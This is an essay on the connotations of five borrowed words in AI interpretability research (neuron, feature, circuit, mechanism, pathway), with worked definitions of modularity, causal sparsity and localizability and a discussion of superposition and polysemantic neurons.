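# What the words neuron, feature, circuit, mechanism and pathway imply in AI interpretability

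## Where the words came from

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts and their causal interactions. The field exists because engineers write a training procedure that sets the network's billions of numbers, rather than choosing them by hand. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the result as a gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it.

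Interpretability researchers have taken most of their names for what they find inside a network from older sciences. Five of these names are central to the field: neuron, feature, circuit, mechanism and pathway. Each was used in biology, engineering or philosophy before anyone applied it to a language model, and each keeps a connotation, which is something a reader infers from the older use and not from the stated definition. Readers usually infer that a network has separable parts, that few parts matter at a time, or that a function sits in one place. Any of these may be true of a given network, but the name alone gives no reason to think so.

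### How a transformer computes

Most current work concerns the transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. It first replaces each token with a vector, a list of *d* numbers. A stack of layers then adds to these vectors, one layer after another. The running total at each position in the text is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

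Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron"). If *h* is the residual stream on entry, and one leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the layer computes:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention block moves information between positions using several attention heads that run in parallel. At every position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. It then takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at each position up to and including the current one, divides by the square root of the number of entries in the query, and converts the results into positive weights that sum to one. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by a fourth matrix that brings it back to *d* numbers. If a sentence mentions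 Mary and later uses "she", a head with suitable matrices can copy information about Mary to the position of "she".

The MLP block works on each position separately:

MLP(h′) = W₂ σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ expands the *d* numbers into a much longer list, and the function σ acts on each entry separately. In the original transformer, σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of the result is a neuron, and its value is the neuron's activation. W₂ then maps the list back to *d* numbers, so neuron *i* adds its activation aᵢ times a fixed vector, the *i*-th column of W₂, to the residual stream. Many newer models use a gated version in which aᵢ is the product of two terms, but the activation is still a single number.

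Each block only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any layer equals the starting vector plus everything that earlier heads and MLPs have added. Barez and colleagues call this view central to the field, since it lets researchers divide a model's computation into contributions from individual components. The components can still depend on one another causally even though their terms in the sum are separate, because what layer 20 adds depends on what layers 1 to 19 added.

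### Ablation and activation patching

Recording activations shows which parts vary with a behaviour. To learn which parts contribute to it, researchers change something inside the network and watch the output.

Ablation means switching a part off. The word comes from surgery and neuroscience, and Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, counts burning and cooling brain tissue among the precedents for the causal experiments that interpretability researchers run. In a network, the researcher sets a part's output to zero, or replaces it with its average over many inputs, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The average is often safer, because the later layers may never have received a zero there in training. If the model completed "The capital of France is" with "Paris" before the ablation but fails afterward, the part mattered for that sentence.

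Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Suppose a researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores every activation. The researcher then runs it on "The capital of Italy is", but overwrites the output of one attention head with the stored value from the France run. Let *m* be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". The usual measure of the head's effect is the share of the difference that the patch restores:

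(m_patched − m_Italy) / (m_France − m_Italy)

A value near 0 means the patch changed almost nothing, and a value near 1 means patching this one head was enough to change the answer from Rome to Paris.

Results from both methods are easy to over-interpret. Later layers can partly make up for a missing part, so an ablation may show a small effect for a component that normally does a lot. An ablation may also show a large effect for a component that only supports the behavior, just as unplugging a radio stops the music even though the plug doesn't produce it. Patching also measures only the effect of what differs between the two chosen inputs. It misses whatever the France and Italy runs have in common, such as the information that the sentence calls for a city.

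### Five borrowed words

Anatomists gave the name "neuron" to the nerve cell in the 1890s. The word entered computing through McCulloch and Pitts's *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943). They began from the "all-or-none" character of nervous activity, meaning that a cell either fires or does not. This let them treat each firing as a proposition, true or false, and a net of cells as a formula in logic. They found that logic can describe the behaviour of every such net, and that for any logical expression meeting certain conditions, there is a net that behaves as the expression describes. They also showed that many rival physiological assumptions are equivalent, in the sense that a net built on one has a counterpart built on another that gives the same results, though perhaps at a different time. The artificial neuron was therefore a deliberate abstraction of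 the nerve cell. A transformer's neuron is even further from the nerve cell, because its output is a graded number and so lacks the all-or-none property that justified the original abstraction.

The term "feature" comes from both pattern recognition and visual neuroscience. In pattern recognition, the engineering of systems that sort inputs into classes, a feature is a measured property of the input that a classifier relies on, such as the number of closed loops in a handwritten digit. In visual neuroscience, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported in 1959 that single cells in a cat's visual cortex responded to bars of light at particular orientations, and scientists came to call such cells feature detectors. Sharkey points out that interpretability researchers use much the same method as Hubel and Wiesel when they collect the inputs that most excite a unit. Because the phrase "feature detector"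 ties a feature to the cell that detects it, it is easy to start calling the detector itself a feature. Interpretability researchers use "feature" for both the property of the input and its detector.

In electrical engineering, a circuit is a closed loop of components through which current flows, and someone has usually designed it. Neuroscientists adopted the word for groups of connected nerve cells that carry out a task, such as a reflex. Engineers also borrowed from neuroscience, as the logic of McCulloch and Pitts helped inspire the design of computer hardware. By the time interpretability researchers adopted the word, it was associated with both wiring diagrams and brains.

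"Mechanism" goes back to clocks and other machines, and philosophers of science made it a technical term for parts and activities organised so that together they produce a phenomenon. Mechanistic interpretability takes its name from the word. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) cites the common description of the field as reverse-engineering a network the way one might reverse-engineer a compiled program. That comparison adds an engineering idea that is not part of the philosophers' term, which is that somebody wrote source code for the program.

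"Pathway" is the vaguest of the five. In biochemistry it means a chain of reactions in which the product of one step is the raw material of the next. In anatomy it means a physical route of nerve fibres, such as the one from the eye to the visual cortex. In both fields, the steps or stations follow an order, and a biologist can identify each one.

### "Zoom In" and its three claims

The essay that brought several of these words together was Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), *Zoom In*, by a team then at OpenAI. Its subject was InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. The team proposed to study it as early biologists studied tissue under the microscope, unit by unit, and spoke of a "cellular biology of deep learning". They summed up the programme in three claims:

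1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer, and often simply to single neurons.
2. Weights connect features to form circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of the network, that is, a set of features together with the weighted connections between them.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. The team called this universality.

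To the first two claims they added that people can rigorously study and understand the features and circuits in question.

The best-supported example was a family of curve detectors, neurons in an early layer that respond to curved edges at particular orientations. Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments for that reading. Images optimised to excite the neurons showed curves, as did the photographs that excited them most. The neurons also responded as expected to artificial curves. When the team rotated an image, one detector gradually stopped responding and the detector for the next orientation started. The incoming weights were arranged as a curve-detecting procedure would require, and the later units that used the detectors responded to circles, spirals and similar shapes. Finally, the team set all the weights of a replacement by hand, using only their understanding of the procedure,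 and the result closely mimicked the original. The last argument is the most convincing, since a wrong account of the weights would be unlikely to produce a working copy. The team acknowledged, however, that the neurons might also respond to some rare second stimulus, and that many of the smaller weights remained unexplained.

The evidence is weaker beyond such cases. The team reported that after thousands of hours of study they thought most neurons were understandable, but conceded that some respond to unrelated things, such as one that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars. They described their evidence for universality as anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for a boundary between coarse and fine texture, in four well-known vision networks, but could not yet tell whether such cases were typical.

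Later researchers built on these claims, but Olah and colleagues had called them "speculative" and cited Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about living cells in 1839. Biologists kept two of them, and the third turned out to be badly wrong. Olah and colleagues also meant their own claims both as empirical statements about networks and as normative statements about how it is useful to understand them. "Features are the fundamental unit" can therefore be a finding, which evidence could overturn, or advice about where to look, which can be useful to a researcher for years even if it isn't true. Someone who reads the sentence outside the essay cannot tell which was meant.

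The essay's glossary is worded more cautiously than its prose. It defines a feature as "a scalar function of the input", which covers any number the network computes from the input, meaningful or not. The glossary presents the idea that such features are typically meaningful as a separate claim. It has no entry for mechanism or pathway, although the essay relies heavily on pathways. In the account of how the network recognises dogs, two mirrored pathways run through three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. They inhibit each other, then join in neurons that respond to both orientations. These are the main routes, but a side note adds that parts of a head also influence the later detectors through more direct pathways that bypass the left and right ones.

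### How a borrowed word carries a claim

In a 1963 book, the philosopher Mary Hesse divided analogies into three parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates them by comparing gas molecules to billiard balls. The positive analogy consists of the properties they share, such as mass. The negative analogy consists of the properties they don't share, such as colour, which only the balls have. The neutral analogy consists of properties not yet known to belong to either group, such as whether molecules scatter off one another with the same cross-section as balls. Research moves properties from the neutral analogy into the positive or the negative one. Niels Bohr's model of the atom fitted hydrogen but failed for atoms with more than one electron, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

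In this scheme, the similarity behind "neuron" is that a unit in an MLP and a nerve cell both combine many inputs of different strengths into one output. The difference is that only the nerve cell has chemistry and spikes spread out in time. The neutral part at first included the question of whether one unit stands for one recognisable thing. Neuroscientists had argued over the same question about brains. They called the extreme case a "gnostic cell", which fires only for something very specific, such as one's grandmother. Davies and Khakzar draw the parallel and warn that nothing guarantees such a one-to-one match in artificial networks.

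Problems arise when people treat a neutral item as a positive one. The psychologist Dedre Gentner, in *Analogy* (2025), describes how analogies lead people to project inferences from a familiar domain onto a new one, and how quickly this transfers information. The speed is useful, but the process doesn't include a check on whether the inferences hold. A reader who hears "circuit" already knows that circuits have components, can be drawn, and can usually be repaired by replacing a faulty piece without rewiring the rest. The reader may then assume the same of the network, even if no one has claimed it.

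In 1976, Drew McDermott warned computer scientists against what he called wishful mnemonics, which *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Paine, 2009) describes as naming a thing after what its author would like it to do instead of what it does. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes the central passage, in which McDermott says that a researcher who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has begged the question and may mislead many people, first of all the researcher. He suggested calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anybody that it implements some part of understanding.

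McDermott's remedy of replacing suggestive names with neutral ones also works for interpretability. "We removed the deception circuit" sounds like a safety result. An experiment could actually have shown that "we removed subgraph 34, and the model gave fewer false answers on this test set", which leaves open what else subgraph 34 does and whether anything else produces false answers. The wishful thinking is different, however. The terms McDermott criticized made programs sound cleverer than they were, while "circuit" and "mechanism" imply little about how clever a model is and instead reflect researchers' hope that they can take the network apart and understand it.

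Mitchell argues that such terms mislead the public and can unconsciously shape how experts think, even if the experts mean them only as shorthand and know that their programs do not literally read or have goals. The claim about the public is easy to believe. To support the claim about experts, she quotes people at IBM and DeepMind. The quotations show insiders speaking loosely, but they do not establish that anyone drew a false conclusion as a result.

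There is also a good case for keeping these words. Technical terms do lose their original connotations. Robert Hooke named the cell after a small room, but biologists no longer think of a room when they use the word. "Circuit" has already lost one connotation in the same way. An electrical circuit is a closed loop, while the graph of a transformer's computation in a single pass has no loops, and it is hard to find anyone this has confused. A definition that people use will replace the old meaning. It is less clear how far this has happened with the other connotations. In a comment on Sharkey's essay, the researcher Adam Shai says that people have been quite sloppy with words like feature and circuit, but that this is excusable at the present stage of understanding and arguably even a good idea.

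Hesse would have defended the borrowing on other grounds. She held that a main function of an analogy is to suggest extensions of a theory, because "more is known about the analogy" than about the new subject, as quoted in CAUSEweb's *Hesse on Models*. The work on curve detectors supports her view. Several of the tests that Olah and colleagues ran are classic methods of visual neuroscience, and the team might not have thought to run them on something called "hidden unit 34". Philosophers disagree about whether an analogy can also make a hypothesis more probable. Hesse argued that some can, if they rest on shared material properties. Paul Bartha replies that the analogy is already part of the background knowledge, so observing it cannot change the probability again. It can only make a conclusion plausible enough to be worth considering. That seems right for interpretability, where a resemblance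 to brains or electronics is a reason to run an experiment, and people should change their beliefs based on the result.

This suggests three questions to ask about each of the five words. What does the word imply, given where it came from? Does the stated definition require this implication? Does evidence show that it holds for the network and task being studied?

The technical definitions of these words include some of their implications but not others, which affects what evidence a researcher needs to give. The word circuit implies a separate piece of machinery with one job. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph whose components jointly contribute to a particular computation or behaviour. The same components could also contribute to other behaviours, so finding a circuit doesn't show that it is separate. Their definition of a feature, however, requires that its activation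 both predict a concept and causally affect the model's behaviour with respect to that concept. A researcher who has only found a direction that correlates with the concept therefore needs a causal experiment before calling it a feature.

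## Modularity, causal sparsity and localizability

Readers tend to infer three properties from the five words: modularity (the parts are separable), causal sparsity (few parts matter at a time) and localizability (a function sits in one place). A trained network, whose inside nobody designed, may have one of these properties without the others. They are easy to confuse because well-designed machines usually have all three. In a car, for example, the brakes are separate from the headlights, and braking depends on only a few parts, which are the same every time.

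### Modularity

There are several definitions of modularity, and they can disagree about the same system.

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its subsystems are strong and those between subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example was a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Heat flows easily between neighbouring cubicles in the same room, but only slowly between cubicles on opposite sides of a room wall. Within hours, each room settles to an even temperature almost independently of the others. Over days, the rooms do affect one another, but only through their average temperatures, so one temperature per room is enough to describe the building.

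Simon also used a parable about two watchmakers, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, to argue that we should expect such systems in nature. Both watchmakers are often interrupted. The one who builds from stable subassemblies loses little work each time, while the other has to start again. Simon thought evolution would favour subassemblies for much the same reason. It is doubtful that the argument carries over to neural networks, because training adjusts all the weights together and doesn't assemble parts that an interruption could undo.

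Physicists who study networks count connections. Newman, in *Finding community structure in networks using the eigenvectors of matrices*, defines the modularity *Q* of a network, for a given division of its nodes into groups, as

Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ [Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m] δ(gᵢ, gⱼ)

Here Aᵢⱼ is 1 if nodes *i* and *j* are connected and 0 if they aren't, kᵢ is the number of connections node *i* has, and *m* is the number of connections in the whole network. δ(gᵢ, gⱼ) is 1 if the two nodes are in the same group and 0 otherwise. kᵢkⱼ/2m is the expected number of connections between *i* and *j* if the network were rewired at random while keeping each node's expected number of connections the same. *Q* is therefore the share of connections that fall within groups, minus the share that would fall there by chance. For example, if two triangles are joined by a single connection and each triangle is a group, six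 of the seven connections fall within groups and half would by chance, so Q = 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36.

Without the subtraction, the best division would always put every node in one group, leaving no connections between groups. With it, that division has a *Q* of zero. Some networks have no division with a positive *Q*, and Newman calls these indivisible in *Modularity and community structure in networks*. In the same paper, he applies the method to an American karate club of the 1970s. Given only the members' friendships, it divided them into exactly the groups that formed when the club later split over a dispute.

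To apply *Q* to a transformer, a researcher must decide what counts as a connection. All the layers share the residual stream, so nearly every component could influence nearly every later one. The value of *Q* depends on which of these links the researcher ignores as too weak.

Philosophers of science have a definition that concerns what happens when someone changes a part. According to Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, a system is modular if it is possible in principle to change the causal relation governing one component without changing the relations governing the others. His example is a block sliding down a plane tilted at angle φ, with acceleration

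a = g sin φ − μ g cos φ

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and μ the coefficient of friction. Greasing the plane lowers μ and leaves the gravity term alone. Moving the plane somewhere with weaker gravity changes the amount of friction, because the block presses less hard on the surface, but friction is still μ times that pressing force. The two relations are separately changeable, so it is right to treat gravity and friction as distinct components.

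Modularity allows a change to one component to affect the others, as long as the causal relationships among the others stay the same. Woodward (2013), in *Mechanistic Explanation*, discusses a contraption in which a falling golf ball pulls a string, the string releases a toy bus, and the bus eventually causes a page to turn. Cutting the string stops the page from turning, but the contraption is still modular because everything after the bus works as before if someone pushes the bus by hand. A large effect on the output after an ablation is therefore not evidence against modularity. Modularity would fail in a case like the hypothetical gene network that Woodward borrows, in which knocking out one gene creates and removes links among the others.

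A transformer's neurons pass this test almost trivially, because each neuron's response to its inputs depends on its own row of weights, which an engineer can edit without touching any other row. The test is only informative about larger parts, such as the group of components that performs a task. Woodward's later paper allows for this difference by treating modularity as a matter of degree, relative to a class of interventions, and as a property of a representation of a system rather than of the system itself. A representation of the brain in terms of "emotion" and "judgement" might fail the test, while one in terms of single neurons might come closer to passing it.

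Cartwright objects in *Modularity* that there can be causality without modularity. Her objection applies to the claim that every causal system must be modular, and matters less if someone only wants to find out whether a particular network is modular.

These definitions can come apart in practice. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network from two densely connected halves of 100 neurons each and varied the fraction *p* of possible connections between them. Each half saw its own handwritten digit. The network had to return one of the digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if they differed, so the halves needed to exchange only one bit of information. A share 1/(1+p) of the connections lies within the halves, and chance would put half of them there, which gives

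Q = 1/(1+p) − 1/2 = ½ (1−p)/(1+p)

Q reaches its maximum of 0.5 when there are no links between the two halves. Béna and Goodman used three measures of how much each half specialised in its own digit. At Q = 0.35, where about 85% of connections are within the halves, they found little or no specialisation. On two of the measures, specialisation began to rise only above Q = 0.49, with fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the halves in place. The exact numbers come from a toy task and probably won't transfer to a language model, but the experiment shows that a network can look modular on a wiring diagram and still work as a single unit.

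For claims about removing or repairing a capability, Woodward's condition is the relevant one, because the claim is about what else changes.

### Causal sparsity and localizability

Causal sparsity concerns how many parts matter on a single input. Let *f(x)* be whatever the researcher measures about the output on input *x*, such as the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome", and let f₋ᵢ(x) be the same measurement after ablating unit *i*. The effect of the unit on that input is

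eᵢ(x) = |f(x) − f₋ᵢ(x)|

The absolute value ensures that units pushing against the answer also count. Adding up the effects of all *n* units gives a total, E(x). The researcher then ranks the units by effect and counts how many it takes to cover 90% of the total:

k(x) = the smallest number of units whose effects sum to at least 0.9 E(x)

The network is causally sparse on *x* if k(x) is a small share of *n*, say at most 10%. The total is the sum of the effects of separate ablations, which may differ from the effect of ablating all the units together.

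Localizability requires the same units to do the work every time. Let *D* be the set of inputs on which the network performs some function. Then

L(D) = the size of the smallest fixed set S for which Σᵢ∈S eᵢ(x) ≥ 0.9 E(x) on every x in D

Sparsity allows the set of important units to change from one input to the next, whereas localizability requires the same set for all inputs. The maximum size of this fixed set is again a convention, and it is sensible to make it larger than the bound for sparsity. Neurologists consider language localized because it depends mainly on the left hemisphere in most people, even though that is half the brain. So suppose a function is localizable if L(D) is at most half of the units.

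A fixed set that works for every input in *D* also works for each one, so L(D) can never be smaller than k(x) for any *x* in *D*. If both properties had the same 10% bound, anything localizable would also be sparse. With the looser bound for localizability, a function can be localizable without being sparse, for example if it sits in one half of a network and uses nearly all of that half on every input.

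The machine learning literature contains another claim about sparsity that sounds similar. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, state the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which concerns the causal processes that generate data. One can write the joint probability of a set of variables as a product of terms, one for each variable given its direct causes:

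P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Πᵢ P(Xᵢ | causes of Xᵢ)

The hypothesis is that small changes in the distribution usually don't affect all of these terms at once. For example, weather stations in Austria and Switzerland stand at different altitudes, but altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both countries. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) uses this assumption to infer which variables cause which from data gathered in several settings.

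The hypothesis is about how few mechanisms change between settings, whereas causal sparsity is about how few units matter on one input. Altitude and its effect on temperature both matter at every weather station, even though only the altitudes differ between the countries. Schölkopf and colleagues derive their hypothesis from the idea that mechanisms can be changed independently, so it is closer to modularity than to causal sparsity.

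### An example with 100 units

Imagine three systems, each with 100 units and two tasks, A and B.

In system 1, A has 100 possible inputs, and each one uses its own unit. B works the same way on the same units. A single unit accounts for the whole effect on any given input, so the system is as sparse as possible. But A can't be localized to fewer than all 100 units, because each unit is needed for one of the inputs.

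In system 2, units 1 to 3 alone perform both tasks on every input, and they contribute equally. Each task is therefore sparse and localizable. But ablating any of the three units harms A and B alike, so ablation can't remove A and keep B.

In system 3, units 1 to 50 contribute equally to task A, units 51 to 100 contribute equally to task B, and the two blocks have no connections between them. For either task, it takes 45 units to cover 90% of the effect on any input, so neither task is sparse. Each task is localizable to its block, and a researcher can ablate one block without disturbing the other task.

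| | Units needed on one input to A, k(x) | Fixed set needed for all inputs to A, L(D) | Can ablation change A without changing B? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1 | 100 | No | Sparse only |
| System 2 | 3 | 3 | No | Sparse and localizable |
| System 3 | 45 | 45 | Yes | Modular and localizable |

Modularity doesn't imply localizability either. If system 1 is changed so that A has 80 inputs, each with its own unit, and B uses the other 20 units, a researcher can now remove A and leave B intact. But A still needs a fixed set of 80 units.

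Large language models resemble system 1 in that different inputs need different parts of the model. *Deja Vu* (2023) describes a test in which researchers ran a model on an input, recorded which attention heads and MLP neurons produced large outputs, and ran the same input again with only those parts. On average they could leave out up to 80% of the heads and 95% of the MLP neurons, but which ones depended on the input. This makes it harder to save computation by skipping the unneeded parts, since a commercial system handles many requests at once and each request needs its own subset. *Polar Sparsity* (2025) mentions an earlier method that grouped requests with similar patterns, but only in batches of four or fewer. These results don't show that individual tasks are hard to localize, because the inputs required different things of the model, and a task could still have a fixed set of neurons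 that is active whenever it comes up.

It's common to find the three properties treated as one. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, argue that the more a system supports localisation, the more mechanistically interpretable it is. They describe localised models as those that avoid entangling many features in complicated interactions, which is closer to modularity. One of their examples is the generalised additive model, which predicts an outcome by adding up separate functions of each input variable:

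y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

An engineer can change any of these functions without changing the others, but every prediction may depend on all of them. Another of their examples is the decision tree, which sorts an input using a series of yes-or-no questions. A full tree ten questions deep contains 1,023 questions but uses only ten of them on any one input, and different inputs take different branches. The additive model is easier to understand than a neural network because it is modular, even though it can be dense. The tree is easier to understand because it is sparse on each input, although a task as a whole can still involve most of its questions.

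### Grain, inputs and threshold

All of these verdicts depend on choices that the researcher makes before running the experiment.

One choice is the grain, or size of the parts. Suppose the 100 units of system 3 belong to ten attention heads, with units 1 to 10 in the first head, and so on. Five heads then serve A and five serve B, so the system is still modular and each task is still localizable. If the units are renumbered so that A uses the odd ones and B the even ones, nothing changes at the level of units. But every head now contains five units for each task, so ablating any head harms both tasks, and covering 90% of the effect on A takes nine of the ten heads. A researcher who studies heads would conclude that the tasks are neither separable nor localizable, while one who studies units would conclude the opposite, and both would have measured correctly. If the whole network is treated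 as one part, no function can count as localizable, because the smallest set of parts that covers it is the entire network.

A finer-grained analysis can also reveal separate parts. The three units of system 2 produce three numbers, which could encode a quantity for A along one direction and a quantity for B along another. Intervening on A's direction might then leave B unchanged, even though ablating any whole unit would change B.

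The choice of inputs matters most for localizability. A researcher who tests system 1 on ten inputs will find ten units that account for everything, and may report that A is localizable to a tenth of the network. Adding inputs can never decrease L(D), so untested inputs could refute any claim that a function is localizable. Averaging effects across inputs causes the opposite error. Each unit in system 1 matters on only one input in 100, so its average effect is 1% of the total. By this measure, 90 units would be needed to reach the threshold, and the sparsest possible system would appear dense.

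The threshold can matter just as much. Suppose three units account for 92% of the total effect on an input and the other 97 share the remaining 8% equally. Three units are enough to meet a 90% threshold, but meeting a 99% threshold takes 88. The extra 9% may be negligible for a description of how the model usually answers, but not for a guarantee about what it will never do.

The type of ablation also matters, since setting a unit to zero and setting it to its average can have different effects. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that ablating a circuit shows an effect for the chosen ablation on the prompts tested, but does not yet establish a unique location. In System 3, for example, any 45 of the first 50 units meet the 90% criterion for A, so two researchers could correctly report different sets.

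### Which word suggests which property

The ratings in the table below are judgements about what a reader would infer from each word's use in its original field. "Circuit" strongly suggests all three properties, so claiming to have found one requires the most evidence to support what readers will infer.

"Mechanism" is harder to rate because the philosophical term and the everyday word differ. Woodward makes independent changeability a necessary condition for an acceptable model of a mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, says that mechanisms need not be localized, and that localization is a useful assumption when searching for them but one that scientists sometimes have to abandon. Someone who thinks of clockwork will probably still expect a mechanism to have a location.

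| Word | Modularity | Causal sparsity | Localizability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Weak: a nerve cell is a distinct object, but it works only with many others | Moderate: a cell either fires or stays silent | Strong: one cell responds to one thing |
| Feature | Moderate: one can list an object's features and vary them separately | Moderate: a few features are often enough to classify an input | Weak for a property of the input, strong for a detector |
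| Circuit | Strong: one can replace a component and leave the rest alone | Strong: a wiring diagram shows a few components and omits everything else | Strong: the components have fixed places |
| Mechanism | Strong: the parts have their own jobs and are separately adjustable | Weak: every gear in a clock matters all the time | Moderate: strong in everyday use, weak in philosophy |
| Pathway | Weak: pathways can cross and share steps | Strong: a signal follows one route out of many | Moderate: the route is fixed, but may run through the whole system |

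## Neuron

The word "neuron" suggests that a network's unit of computation is also a unit of meaning. It leads readers to expect that every neuron stands for something a person could name, and that every concept or fact has its own neuron. The first can be true without the second if each neuron has a clear role but every fact depends on many neurons. Evidence from 2026 suggests that large language models are close to this, though researchers disagree about how close.

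### What the unit shares with a nerve cell

A nerve cell receives signals from other cells at thousands of junctions. Some signals push it towards firing and others hold it back. If the push is strong enough, the cell sends a short electrical pulse, or spike, along a fibre to further cells. An MLP neuron is broadly similar in that it also combines many weighted inputs into one output.

An MLP neuron lacks nearly all the other properties of a nerve cell. Spikes can carry information in their timing, and a nerve cell needs a moment to recover after each one. An MLP neuron produces a single number at each token and keeps no record of the number it produced at the previous token. A nerve cell also receives many of its inputs on dendrites, branches where neighbouring signals can strengthen one another before they reach the cell body, so one cell can perform some of the computation of a small network.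 An MLP neuron has no branches and no chemistry, whereas in the brain substances such as dopamine change how whole populations of cells respond.

These differences don't settle whether a unit has one meaning, because neuroscientists have had the same dispute about real cells. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported a cell in an epilepsy patient's brain that fired for different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and for almost none of the other pictures. It looked like a "grandmother cell", a cell that responds to only one person or thing, which many neuroscientists had thought absurd. But the team had recorded from a tiny fraction of the patient's cells and shown around a hundred pictures. If only one cell responded to Aniston, they would almost certainly have missed it. So either many cells respond to her, or this cell also responds to things they didn't show, or both.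 The same caution applies to an artificial neuron tested on a limited sample of text.

### The SwiGLU neuron

The gated MLP of many newer models is called SwiGLU. Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the same input, after passing the first through a function called SiLU:

aᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x)

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here *x* is the rescaled residual stream at one position, and gᵢ and uᵢ are neuron *i*'s two learned lists of weights. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first factor works as a gate. If the gate's sum is 4, the activation is about 11.8 when the other sum is 3 and about −11.8 when it is −3. If the gate's sum is −4 and the other sum is 3, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is about −0.2.

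Like any MLP neuron, a SwiGLU neuron adds its activation, aᵢ, times a fixed vector, wᵢ, to the residual stream. The context determines only the size and sign of aᵢ. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare this to adding a steering vector, which researchers do to change a model's behaviour. Unlike a ReLU neuron, a SwiGLU neuron can also subtract its vector. The inputs that produce strong positive activations may have little in common with those that produce strong negative ones, so some researchers describe each sign separately and call it a pole of the neuron.

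The architecture of a transformer gives more reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful than individual entries of the residual stream. An engineer could rotate the whole space of the residual stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model with the same outputs, so the individual entries have no special status. This doesn't work for neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately and gives different results after a rotation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard term "privileged basis" for a set of axes that, like the neurons, can't be rotated freely. The architecture encourages meaningful directions to line up with the neurons, but it doesn't force them to.

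### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Individual neurons often seemed not to correspond to single concepts. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Interpretability researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The word "seemingly" matters because whether two things look unrelated depends on who is looking and how closely.

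The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features (here, properties of the input) than it has neurons, as overlapping directions. The argument for it is geometric. A layer with *d* neurons has room for only *d* directions that are all at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Two random directions typically have a dot product of about 1/√d, or 0.016 when *d* is 4,096. If one allows dot products of up to ε between any two directions, there is room for at least

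n ≈ e^(dε²/4)

of them. With 4,096 neurons and ε = 0.1, that comes to about 28,000 directions. With ε = 0.2, it is more than 10¹⁷.

Superposition adds noise when a later layer reads a feature. The layer takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction, and every other active feature adds a small error. If *k* other features are active at the same strength and the directions are random, the errors add up to about √(k/d) times the signal, where *d* is the number of dimensions. When *d* is 4,096, the noise is about a tenth of the signal with 40 other active features, and as large as the signal with 4,096. Superposition is therefore useful only if few features are active at once. That is plausible for language, since any given person or topic comes up in few sentences.

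Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that training can produce this arrangement. They trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

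If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, polysemantic neurons are hard to avoid, because many features have to share neurons. But polysemantic neurons don't imply that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* treats polysemanticity as an observation and superposition as one possible cause. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, A and B. If one neuron's activation is A + B and the other's is A − B, both neurons respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. A rotation would separate the two features.

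In 2023 two teams tried to measure how interpretable the neurons in language models were. Cammarata recalls both results in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Researchers at Anthropic rated neurons in a small one-layer model on a 14-point rubric, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, a team that included Cammarata had a language model write an explanation of each neuron, then tested how well the explanation predicted the neuron's activations. By their most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

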